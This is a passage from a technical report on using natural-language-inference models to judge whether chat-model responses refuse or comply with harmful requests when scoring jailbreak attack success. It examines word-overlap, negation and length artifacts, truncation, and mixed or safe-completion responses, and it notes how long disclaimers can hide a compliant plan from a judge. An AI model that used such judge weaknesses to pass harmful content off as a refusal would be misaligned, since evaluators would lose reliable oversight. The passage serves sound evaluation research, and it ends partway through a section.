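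Adding the request to the premise would supply the missing information, but it would also put the request's words in front of every response, so even "I can't help with that" would overlap heavily with the hypothesis. This could replace false negatives with false positives.

### A worked example

As a harmless example, suppose a model is supposed to refuse the request "Tell me how to make pancakes." In construction (a), the refusal hypothesis is "The assistant refuses to answer", and the judge counts anything except entailment as compliance. In construction (b), the content hypothesis is "This text explains how to make pancakes", and the judge counts entailment as compliance.

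Overlap is the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|h \cap p|}{|h|}$$

Here $h$ and $p$ are the sets of words in the hypothesis and the premise. The table gives the overlap for construction (b), counting only exact matches. The last two columns are predictions, not test results.

| Response | Complies? | Overlap with (b) | Predicted result for (a) | Predicted result for (b) |
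|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | No | 0 of 7 | Entailment, correct | Neutral or contradiction, correct |
| "I can't explain how to make pancakes." | No | 4 of 7 | Entailment, correct | Possible entailment, a false positive |
| "Never try to make pancakes, because hot oil burns." | No | 3 of 7 | Neutral, a false positive | Possible entailment, a false positive |
| "Here is how to store pancakes: cool them, then freeze them." | No | 3 of 7 | Neutral or contradiction, a false positive | Possible entailment, a false positive |
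| "Here is how to make pancakes: whisk flour, milk and eggs, then fry." | Yes | 4 of 7 | Contradiction, correct | Entailment, correct |
| "Whisk flour, milk and eggs. Pour into a hot pan. Flip once." | Yes | 0 of 7 | Neutral or contradiction, correct | Possible neutral, a false negative |

Word overlap can't separate compliance from refusal in these examples. The refusal that names pancakes has the same overlap as the recipe that names them, and the stock refusal has the same overlap as the recipe that doesn't. To classify all four correctly, the model has to detect whether each response fulfills the request or declines it.

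The refusal hypothesis, "The assistant refuses to answer", avoids the problem with the restated request, but it shares no words with "I can't help with that". A model that relies on word overlap might therefore miss even a stock refusal. Adding "can't help" to the hypothesis would fix this, but it would also make the judge more like the phrase list it was meant to replace. The warning and the storage advice could be misclassified under both hypotheses, so agreement between the two wouldn't show that either was right.

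### How far the comparison with HANS holds

In HANS, every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise. A compliance hypothesis usually shares only some of its words with the response, because few responses contain phrases such as "this text explains".

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and sorted SNLI pairs into seven groups by word overlap. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent for five of those groups.

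| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above 0% and under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The strong bias towards entailment appears only when the overlap is complete. The pancake refusal has 57% overlap, and in that range both models were right on at least 90% of non-entailed pairs. BERT's failure rates of 84% or more on HANS are therefore a poor estimate of how often a judge mislabels refusals.

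However, the low error rates in the middle of the table may understate the error rate on refusals. Many non-entailed SNLI pairs describe plainly different events, whereas a refusal can repeat the request's key words exactly and lack only the words from the template. The hate speech results also suggest that mentions can mislead a model without any literal overlap. The model that Goldzycher and Schneider tested mislabelled every denouncement of hate but was right on 96.0% of neutral statements about protected groups, so naming a group alone doesn't explain the errors on denouncements.

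The choice of hypothesis could also recreate the conditions in HANS. If a researcher uses the phrase "how to make pancakes" as the hypothesis, the whole phrase appears in the refusal "I can't explain how to make pancakes." A full descriptive sentence is safer because a refusal will usually lack some of its words.

The prediction about false negatives has stronger support. With little or no overlap, BERT missed about 40% of entailed pairs and RoBERTa missed between a fifth and a third. Rajaee and colleagues tried three methods of reducing the bias, all of which helped with non-entailed pairs at full overlap but not with entailed pairs at low overlap. Some of the apparent errors may be wrong labels in SNLI, since the researchers acknowledge that its labels are noisy, especially for unusual pairs. On the other hand, the pairs are short captions, such as "A couple sits in the grass" and "People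 are outside", and it may be harder to work out that a list of steps is a pancake recipe.

Researchers could easily test both predictions with matched responses like those in the pancake example. For each request, they would write a refusal and an answer that repeat the same key words, and another pair that avoids them. If the entailment score varies more with the repeated words than with compliance, the judge is relying on overlap.

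## Negation and other cue words

Some words predict an entailment label regardless of the other text, because the crowd workers who wrote the training data fell into habits. Researchers call such a pattern an annotation artifact. The best-known artifact links negation to contradiction. Refusals often contain negation ("I can't help with that"), but so do many instructions ("Do not open the valve yet"), so a judge that relies on negation could make errors in both directions.

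### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on only the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI, without the premises. They used fastText, a simple program that treats a text as a collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. Without the premise there is no inference to make, so on a dataset without artifacts the classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label (the majority baseline). Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test with InferSent, a neural network that processes a sentence in both directions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

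| | SNLI | MultiNLI, genres in the training data | MultiNLI, other genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues, hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Majority baseline | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Poliak and colleagues, hypothesis only | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| Majority baseline | 34.3 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

Both classifiers labeled about two thirds of SNLI correctly without seeing the premises. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people wrote the hypotheses.

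To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word $w$ and each label $c$:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The value is positive when a word appears with a label more often than it would by chance. The words with the highest values suggest how the workers approached the task.

| Label | Typical words | Likely habit |
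|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | Replace something specific with something general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, favorite, first, because | Add a plausible detail or a reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, cat | Deny the premise, or name something incompatible with it |

The instructions given to SNLI's workers may have encouraged these habits. Their example of a hypothesis that follows from a caption about dogs, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the words most strongly associated with entailment. Negation is especially strongly associated with contradiction. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 84% of those containing "no".

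However, even the strongest cue words are rare. None of the top five for contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of contradictory hypotheses in SNLI, or 7.6% in MultiNLI. The classifiers must therefore have combined many weak cues, including hypothesis length in SNLI, where neutral hypotheses tend to be longer.

These results show that the cues exist, but not that full entailment models use them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three models that saw both texts scored 92% to 93% on the easy SNLI pairs and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts. This is probably true, but easy pairs may also be easier for legitimate reasons, such as requiring only the inference that a dog is an animal. The scores on hard pairs are about twice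 what guessing would achieve, so the models had learned more than the cues.

Newer training data can have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses correctly labeled 88% of pairs written by GPT-4. Language models apparently write contradictions much as crowd workers do.

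### Which text the bias acts on

For an entailment judge, the effect of a hypothesis bias depends on what is in the hypothesis. Let $s$ be the judge's score for a premise $p$ and hypothesis $h$, such as the entailment logit minus the contradiction logit. Suppose that it has two parts:

$$s(p,h) = m(p,h) + b(h)$$

Here $m$ is the contribution from comparing the texts, and $b$ is that from the hypothesis alone. Real models may not simply add the two, but the formula makes the consequences easy to see.

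If every response is tested against the same hypothesis, such as "The assistant refuses to answer", then $b$ shifts all the scores equally, and shifting the threshold by the same amount cancels it. The bias does harm only if the researcher keeps a default threshold. For example, the negation in "The assistant does not answer the question" could push every response towards contradiction and make the judge miss refusals. This may be one reason small changes in wording had such large effects in Goldzycher and Schneider's hate speech tests, which used a fixed threshold of 0.5.

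A content hypothesis contains the request, so $b$ changes with the request. Suppose the comparison $m$ works perfectly, giving 2 to every compliant response and −2 to every refusal. The biases in this table are invented.

| Hypothesis | Bias | Score if the response complies | Score if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This text explains how to burgle a house." | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| "This text explains how to burgle a house so that nobody notices." | −5 | −3 | −7 |

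No single threshold works for both requests, because the compliant response to the second scores lower than the refusal of the first. The judge will therefore probably produce more false negatives on requests that contain words such as "nobody", "never" or "no", which may be common in harmful requests because these often ask how to avoid being noticed. The biases are the same for two chat models that answer the same requests, so they should distort comparisons between the models less than comparisons between categories of harm, such as fraud and violence, whose requests use different words. A researcher could estimate each bias by pairing the hypothesis with several irrelevant texts, then subtract it from the score.

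The bias is most dangerous when the response is the hypothesis, as in construction (c), which uses the request as the premise, because it then acts directly on the response's wording. The judge might label "I can't help with that" a contradiction merely because it contains "can't". That label is correct for a refusal in this construction, so the judge would look accurate on stock refusals, but it could give the same label to a set of instructions containing "never". The order of the texts also matters for garak's MustContradictNLI. If the response is the hypothesis there, a reply might be counted as correcting a false claim just because it contains "no".

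In the other constructions the response is the premise, so the hypothesis-only results don't directly apply to it. SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis for each label for every caption, so the caption alone reveals almost nothing about the label. A model could still learn rules about the combination of the two texts. McCoy and colleagues' counts from MultiNLI suggest one such rule, that negation in the premise but not the hypothesis means "not entailed". A refusal paired with a content hypothesis fits this pattern.

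### What happens when researchers add negation

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, added the phrase "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set. The phrase is always true, so the correct label stays the same. On the genres that also appear in the training data, the average accuracy of six models fell from 70.5% to 47.2%.

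This is weaker evidence that "not" misleads models than it looks, because average accuracy also fell, to 53.3%, when Naik and colleagues added "and true is true", which has no negation. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from adding irrelevant words of any kind. Unexpectedly, they also found more pairs wrongly labelled neutral but no increase in pairs wrongly labelled contradiction. The six models are older than BERT, and the negation was always irrelevant and in the hypothesis.

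Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) designed a more realistic test in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*. They first looked at how existing datasets use negation. Only 1.2% of SNLI's sentences contain a negation, compared with 22.6% of MultiNLI's and between 9% and 30% of those in ordinary English text. In a sample of pairs with negation, a reader could ignore the negation and still correctly label 48% of the SNLI pairs and 52% of the MultiNLI pairs. High scores on these datasets are therefore weak evidence that a model understands negation.

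The researchers then took 500 pairs from each of three datasets and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. People relabelled the resulting 4,500 pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent for RoBERTa models trained on the original SNLI or MultiNLI data, with the majority baseline in brackets.

| Test pairs | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 91.6 (33.8) | 87.9 (35.5) |
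| Negation added to the premise | 46.4 (62.0) | 66.2 (45.8) |
| Negation added to the hypothesis | 63.6 (41.0) | 70.4 (47.6) |
| Negation added to both | 45.8 (69.8) | 63.6 (47.0) |

The second row is the most relevant to an entailment judge, because the premise is usually the response and a content hypothesis usually contains no negation. In that row, the model trained on SNLI did worse than a program that always answered "neutral". The model trained on MultiNLI did better but still got a third of the pairs wrong. Hossain and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the models chose, so their results don't show whether errors caused by negation would raise or lower an attack success rate.

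Larger models of the same type have the same weakness. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) tested RoBERTa-large on these pairs. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on the original MultiNLI pairs to 69.9% on the negated ones, and from 93.1% to 56.0% on SNLI. They also trained models further on Wikipedia text, using tasks such as predicting whether the next sentence contains a negation. This helped BERT but changed RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the negated MultiNLI pairs by no more than 0.2 points.

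In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on SNLI and tested them on NMoNLI, a set of modified SNLI sentences. According to *ScoNe* (2023), another negation benchmark, the negation in NMoNLI reverses the usual direction of entailment between a specific word and a general one. "The man is eating an apple" entails "The man is eating fruit", but "The man is not eating fruit" entails "The man is not eating an apple". Both models scored 6.0%, far below chance, so they were making the same mistake consistently, probably by answering as if "not" were absent.

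A model can therefore treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, as the hypothesis-only studies suggest, or overlook the word, as NMoNLI suggests. The same model may make either of these opposite errors depending on the sentence.

Training on examples like those in the test helps, but the improvement may not carry over to other examples. Tan and Blanco report accuracies above 99% on several test subsets after training models on the negation benchmarks' own data. When Hossain and colleagues added 70% of their negated pairs to the training data, RoBERTa's accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from 52.0% to 75.3% for SNLI, but only from 64.0% to 67.3% for MultiNLI. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple network on pairs ending in "and false is not true", and its accuracy on that test recovered to 68.9%. When the test pairs used "green is not red" instead, the same network scored 49.0%.

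The best evidence that models can handle negation comes from general-purpose language models. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave such models short statements and asked whether a claim was true, false or undetermined. For example, "John did not visit PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false but leaves "John visited PlaceB" undetermined. In one test, where only one of three statements was relevant to the claim, Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time, and adding or removing a negation in an irrelevant statement almost never changed its answer. A judge needs this skill when a compliant response contains an incidental "do not". But four of the seven models tested scored below 60% when the statement and the claim described different events. The sentences were also much simpler than a chat response, and even Phi-4 Mini, the smaller of the two models the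 researchers studied closely, is many times larger than a typical entailment model.

### Cue words in ChatGPT's refusals

An early study of ChatGPT suggests that refusals and compliant answers differ in vocabulary, so cue words may matter. For *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) sent ChatGPT a mix of offensive and harmless prompts, labelled 1,706 responses by hand as compliance or refusal, and trained classifiers on the responses.

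A fine-tuned BERT labelled 96.5% of responses correctly. Logistic regression, which gives each word or short phrase a fixed weight and sums the weights, reached 90.6%. Always answering "compliance" would have been right for about 62% of the full set. Weighted phrases were therefore enough to identify most refusals, at least in this dataset.

Judging by the weights, "cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model" strongly predicted a refusal. More surprisingly, "the" predicted compliance, which Reuter and Schulze suggest may reflect the declarative style of compliant answers. But the word has nothing to do with whether a response fulfils a request, and a lecture on why burglary is wrong would also use it often.

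The study also includes a harder task, predicting from the prompt alone whether ChatGPT would refuse, on which BERT was 75.9% accurate. Words in the prompt such as "trump", "girls" and "stupid" predicted refusal, so they show which subjects ChatGPT avoided, not how it phrased its refusals.

The 96.5% isn't an estimate of an entailment judge's accuracy, because Reuter and Schulze trained BERT directly on labelled refusals, whereas an off-the-shelf entailment model has to apply what it learned from captions and similar text. Their data may also have made the task easier than usual. About 40% of the prompts came from eight templates about political figures, most of which asked for a poem, so a classifier could often recognise compliance just by detecting verse. "AI language model" was a phrase that one chatbot used often in 2023, and a cue like that can disappear with the next version.

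Their hand labels also show that responses often fail to comply without openly refusing. Of the 646 responses they counted as refusals, 215 (a third) answered a related but more acceptable question. Another 61 contradicted an assumption in the prompt. A further 21 disavowed an answer and then gave it, which this report counts as compliance.

### Predicted errors

The two ways of failing on negation lead to different errors. The table reuses the request "Tell me how to make pancakes" and the content hypothesis "This text explains how to make pancakes." The last two columns are predictions.

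| Response | Complies? | If the model treats negation as a sign of contradiction | If the model overlooks negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Whisk flour, milk and eggs, then fry. Do not overmix. Never leave the pan." | Yes | Refusal, a false negative | Compliance, correct |
| "I can't explain how to make pancakes." | No | Refusal, correct | Compliance, a false positive |
| "Making pancakes is a bad habit, and you should think about your health." | No | Possible compliance, a false positive | Possible compliance, a false positive |
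| "Here is how to make porridge: simmer oats in milk." | No | Possible compliance, a false positive | Possible compliance, a false positive |

The false negative on the recipe is the more speculative of these predictions. It requires the model to react to negation anywhere in the premise, even when it is unrelated to the hypothesis, but the strongest evidence for negation as a cue comes from hypotheses. If the prediction is right, the model would misclassify some of the most useful harmful answers as refusals. Detailed instructions for a dangerous task tend to include warnings about what to avoid, so a thorough answer could look more like a refusal than a vague answer would.

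The false positives on the lecture and the porridge recipe are more likely, because they don't depend on how the model handles negation. Neither response contains any, so a judge that has learned to recognise refusals by their negation has no cue to detect. As with the pancake warning and storage advice, shared words could raise the entailment score, and switching to the refusal hypothesis wouldn't help. If other chat models redirect users as often as ChatGPT did in Reuter and Schulze's data, these errors could affect a large share of safe responses.

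Refusals can also express negation without "not", as in "I'm unable to help" or "I must decline." Most of the tests above used "not", so they provide little evidence about such phrases. Tan and Blanco provide some evidence from question answering, where RoBERTa-large correctly answered 51.3% of questions about negation by prefix or suffix, as in "unable", and 57.2% of questions about single negative words such as "not". BERT-large did about equally well on both. An entailment judge might therefore recognise "I can't help" more reliably than "I'm unable to help", and two chat models that refuse equally often could receive different scores because they phrase refusals differently.

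## Long responses and responses that both refuse and comply

Entailment models are trained mostly on premises of one or two sentences, but chat responses often run to several hundred words. A long response may exceed the model's input limit. Even if it fits, it may refuse in one sentence and comply in another, and the model still has to assign it a single label.

### Training premises and chat responses

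Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, measured the premises in their entailment model's training data. They found that the average premise has 28 tokens in MultiNLI and 80 in ANLI, both longer than SNLI's short captions. About nine in ten MultiNLI premises have 50 tokens or fewer.

Chat responses can be far longer. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) is a collection of conversations between volunteers and 20 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four of its published examples, about motorcycles, time management, food and exercise, contain seven substantial replies of about 180 to 1,200 words. Their median length is about 550 words, at least 20 times that of the average MultiNLI premise. Seven answers to harmless questions give only a rough idea of how long a compliant answer might be. A stock refusal,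 by contrast, is about as long as a training premise.

Length alone doesn't always cause errors. Schuster and colleagues tested their model on DocNLI, a dataset with document-length premises. For hypotheses of 20 tokens or fewer, which would include most compliance hypotheses, performance held up on premises much longer than those in training and fell sharply only near the model's input limit. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, had less success using entailment models to check news summaries. In early tests, the models failed on documents of 50 or more sentences. In one shorter example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed its summary, although nothing in the article supported the summary's last sentence.

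### Truncation

Many entailment models accept at most 512 tokens, and the software usually discards any text past the limit. The limit in garak's MustContradictNLI is 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words, and the claim being tested may count toward that limit.

Suppose a compliance judge had the same limit, and a response spent 200 words on why burglary is wrong before giving a workable plan. The judge would receive only the disclaimer, so even a perfect entailment model would label the response a refusal. With a content hypothesis, truncation therefore mainly causes false negatives, and it lowers the measured attack success rate most for chat models that put their warnings first.

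Truncation does less harm when the important information comes early, as it usually does in news stories. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work on DocNLI, a dataset made up mostly of news, in which a model that truncated its input scored an F1 of 61.3 and one that accepted longer inputs scored 44.4. The truncating model was also larger, which may explain some of the gap. A mixed response may start with a refusal and comply later, so truncation could remove the compliant part.

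Language-model judges can also have input limits. In the pilot study of *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, the judges received at most 4,000 characters of each response. Researchers can easily count the responses that exceed a judge's limit and should report that number alongside the attack success rate. A model with a longer input limit, like some newer refusal classifiers, would avoid truncation but could still misjudge a response that both refuses and complies.

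### Splitting the response into sentences

The usual remedy is to split the premise into sentences, score each one against the hypothesis and combine the scores. SummaC does this for news summaries by estimating the probability that each article sentence entails each summary sentence. It keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these to score the whole summary. In the example above, the unsupported summary sentence scored 0.04 and the other two scored 0.98 and 0.99, which brought the overall score down from 0.91 to 0.67.

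A compliance judge has only one hypothesis, so it needs only the first step. If $e_i$ is the entailment score of sentence $i$ in a response of $n$ sentences, the two simplest rules are:

$$S_{\max} = \max_i e_i \qquad\qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

Laban and colleagues tested SummaC on six datasets of summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the source. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, so guessing scores 50%. An entailment model given the whole article and summary scored 61.3%, and SummaC scored 72.1%. A version trained on 10,000 artificial examples to combine the sentence scores reached 74.4%.

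Splitting explains only part of the improvement, because SummaC also used a model with better training data. The table compares two models before and after splitting the article, with the summary always split into sentences. VitaminC is a fact-checking dataset that includes pairs of similar passages, one supporting a claim and the other refuting it.

| Unit of the article used as premise | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC |
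|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraph | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting helped the first model a great deal but didn't help the second. Because splitting may not improve a particular entailment judge, a researcher should test the judge with and without it on labelled responses.

The case for splitting is stronger when the text is too long for the model's input. On DocNLI pairs with a short hypothesis and a premise of more than 512 tokens, splitting raised the F1 of the model that Schuster and colleagues trained from 21 to 41. Part of that gain must come from text that truncation would have removed.

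Splitting also makes the judge slower. On one graphics card, the whole-article model processed 6,200 documents a minute and SummaC about 435. A compliance judge would lose less speed because it has one hypothesis instead of several summary sentences, but a 30-sentence response would still need 30 runs. Chat responses can also be hard to split into sentences. One ThoughtTrace reply explains a motorcycle's controls largely in tables, and a program has no sentences.

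### What each way of combining scores gets wrong

In SummaC's tests, keeping the highest score for each summary sentence gave 72.1%, averaging the scores gave 62.8%, and keeping the lowest gave 55.7%. The maximum suits this task because one sentence of an article can be enough to support a fact. It also seems to suit detecting compliance, since a single sentence can contain what the user asked for.

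However, the maximum gives a safe response many chances to be misclassified. If the judge wrongly scores a fraction $\varepsilon$ of safe sentences as compliance, and the errors are independent, the chance that a safe response of $n$ sentences produces a false positive is:

$$P(\text{false positive}) = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the judge misclassifies 2% of safe sentences, a one-sentence refusal has a 2% chance of counting as compliance. At 10 sentences the chance is 18%, and at 30 it is $1-0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. Two equally safe chat models could therefore get very different attack success rates just because one writes longer explanations of its refusals. To keep the chance at 5% for 30 sentences, the judge could misclassify only about one safe sentence in 600.

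The 2% error rate is an assumption, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. Sentences in the same response share a topic and style, so errors will tend to cluster in the same responses, which would bring the figure below 45%. But sentences that name the harmful act may have a rate well above 2% because of the word overlap discussed earlier.

A higher threshold would reduce these errors but produce more false negatives. Schuster and colleagues used 500 DocNLI examples to choose a threshold for whole documents, and raised it from 0.5 to 0.95. F1 on the test set rose from 34.5 to 40.8, but the share of entailed pairs that the model detected fell from 80% to 59%. Dropping the neutral score at a threshold of 0.5 instead raised that share from 80% to 95%, but the share of entailment labels that were correct fell from 22% to 19%. This fits the prediction that dropping neutral inflates entailment.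 The effect could be worse after splitting, because most sentences in any response should be neutral towards the hypothesis.

Averaging sentence scores limits the effect of a single error but can hide a short compliant passage. The next table shows three responses of 30 sentences each, with invented scores and a threshold of 0.5.

| Response | Complies? | Sentence scores | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
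| A refusal with a long explanation | No | One of 0.90, 29 of 0.05 | 0.90, a false positive | 0.08, correct |
| A long warning with a short plan | Yes | Three of 0.95, 27 of 0.05 | 0.95, correct | 0.14, a false negative |
| A plan spread over every sentence | Yes | 30 of 0.30 | 0.30, a false negative | 0.30, a false negative |

Lowering the threshold for the mean to 0.1 would fix all three verdicts, but only because the short plan has three sentences. A one-sentence plan would have the same mean as the refusal with one error, so no threshold could separate them.

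Both rules fail on the last response because no single sentence fulfils the request. Splitting changes what "this text" refers to, so "This text explains how to make pancakes" may be true of a whole recipe but not of "Flip once." Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that sentence-by-sentence scoring doesn't directly support conclusions that depend on several sentences. They didn't find this a problem in practice because most sentences in their contracts and articles made sense on their own, which is less likely for steps in a procedure. SummaC's results show a similar weakness. With the summary kept whole, the model trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC scored 72.1% when the premise was the whole article, but 68.4% when the premises were single sentences.

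Overlapping windows of several sentences might be a reasonable compromise, because they keep neighbouring steps together and still reach the end of a long response. However, each window would add a chance for error, and a procedure longer than one window could still go undetected. If the response fits within the limit, it makes sense to score it whole first, as Schuster and colleagues also suggest for short hypotheses.

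### Responses that change direction

Mixed responses cause measurable errors for simpler judges. In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) made language models refuse to discuss harmless subjects such as rivers. They then tested several ways of detecting the refusals on 934 responses they had labelled by hand, half of them compliant.

A list of refusal phrases mislabelled 61 of the 467 compliant responses (13.1%) as refusals. Vasisht and colleagues found that these errors came from responses that began by refusing and then answered, typically after the word "However". They added a rule that changes the label to compliance if more than 100 words follow the refusal phrase and include a phrase such as "however, here" or "but I can". The rule reduced these errors to 41 (8.8%) but increased the number of refusals mislabelled as compliance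 from 11 to 17. GPT-4o, given examples and told to reason step by step, mislabelled 37 compliant responses and 24 refusals, so the simple rule did about as well overall.

The rule works only when the refusal comes before the compliance. If a response gives the information first and ends with "I cannot help any further", few words follow the refusal phrase, so the label remains refusal.

In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of error in a different task. They asked language models to predict, yes or no, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. GPT-4o often wrote several paragraphs of caveats before answering "yes". A phrase matcher adapted from XSTest's labelled many of these answers as refusals. The researchers fixed this by searching for an answer before searching for refusal phrases, and found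 almost no remaining errors in a manual check.

Searching for the answer first also makes sense for harmful requests, but a burglary plan is much harder to recognise than the phrase "would be yes".

Neither study tested an entailment model, so the results in this table are predictions.

| Judge | Refusal first, plan later | Plan first, refusal later |
|---|---|---|
| Content hypothesis, input cut at 256 tokens | False negative if the plan starts after the cut | Probably correct |
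| Refusal hypothesis, whole response | Probable false negative | Possible false negative |
| Content hypothesis, whole response | Correct unless the refusal lowers the score too far | The same |
| Content hypothesis, highest sentence score | Correct if one sentence of the plan is enough | The same |
| Content hypothesis, strongest label from any sentence | Depends on which sentence scores higher | The same |

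The last row is one of the rules that Schuster and colleagues tested. It chooses the larger of the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score, provided that the larger score exceeds 0.5. Suppose "I can't explain how to burgle a house" contradicts the hypothesis with a probability of 0.99, and the highest-scoring sentence of the plan entails it with a probability of 0.90. The judge would label the response a refusal even though it detected the plan.

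They also tried a second step that joins the most strongly entailing and contradicting sentences and runs the model on them again. This raised the average F1 on ContractNLI, a set of legal contracts averaging 80 sentences, from 41.5 to 52.8. A contract should be consistent on each question, so it makes sense to weigh conflicting clauses against each other. In a mixed response, however, the plan counts as compliance regardless of the refusal, so a compliance judge should use the highest entailment score and ignore contradictions elsewhere.

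Recent studies, like the older benchmarks, differ in how they score mixed responses. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) and *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) count a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a study of removing knowledge from models, marks any response containing a refusal as wrong, even when the correct answer follows.

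*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* records refusal and unsafe compliance as separate labels that can both be positive, so a mixed response doesn't have to fit one category. An entailment judge could do the same by testing one hypothesis for each label. This would double the computation, but readers could see how many responses are mixed and apply their own definition.

### Safe completions and longer refusals

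Developers have begun training models to do more than refuse, which makes it harder to infer compliance from a response's length or structure. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to either comply or refuse, depending mainly on the user's apparent intent. With safe completions, a model learns to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives.

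During reinforcement learning, each response receives a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it isn't helpful. A model can get a high reward on a dangerous request by explaining its refusal and suggesting a safe alternative, so the reward formula encourages longer refusals.

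One example is a request for technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's older o3 model answered one version in full and refused a more suspicious version with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." GPT-5 answered the first version with a refusal of about 160 words that lists the details it won't give, recommends safety standards and certified equipment, and offers to draft a checklist. If its roughly eight sentences were scored separately at the 2% error rate assumed above, GPT-5's refusal would have about a 15% chance of being counted as compliance, compared with 2% for o3's.

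The change affects more than a few examples. Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with an otherwise similar model on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model's safe responses scored over a point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a four-point scale where a bare refusal scores one. The two models were about equally safe.

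A refusal that offers safe alternatives can have the same structure as a mixed response. Both may contain a refusal followed by "However, I can" and several more paragraphs. The rule from Vasisht and colleagues would label many such refusals as compliance, although it worked well on the responses they designed it for. An entailment judge has to determine from the content whether the response provides the help the user asked for.

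Other recent work also moves away from short refusals. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trains models on 8,019 examples that acknowledge the user's need, explain the refusal and suggest something constructive. Kwon and colleagues get a similar result without retraining. They adjust a model's internal activations as it writes, steering it less towards refusal and more towards alternatives as the response goes on.

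In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the reasons for refusing, without the usual "I'm sorry, but I cannot". When asked how to blow up a house, the model replied that this was "highly illegal and dangerous" and urged the user to follow the law. Like the burglary warning, such a reply could become a false positive under the refusal hypothesis.

Responses that give only general guidance are also hard to classify. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not detailed instructions. If a user asks for the most effective methods of stealing cars and receives such an overview, an entailment model would be correct to label "This text explains how thieves steal cars" as entailed. The response supplies part of what the user asked for, yet OpenAI would count it as safe. The hypothesis could instead mention "detailed, usable instructions",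 but the model would then have to judge how much detail makes instructions usable, which its training pairs rarely require.

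## Performance on unfamiliar text and safety-related text

Chat responses also differ from an entailment model's training data in subject and style, a mismatch known as distribution shift. Nobody appears to have measured how much accuracy an entailment judge loses from this shift, but researchers have measured accuracy under other shifts, including some involving safety-related text.

### Transfer between entailment datasets

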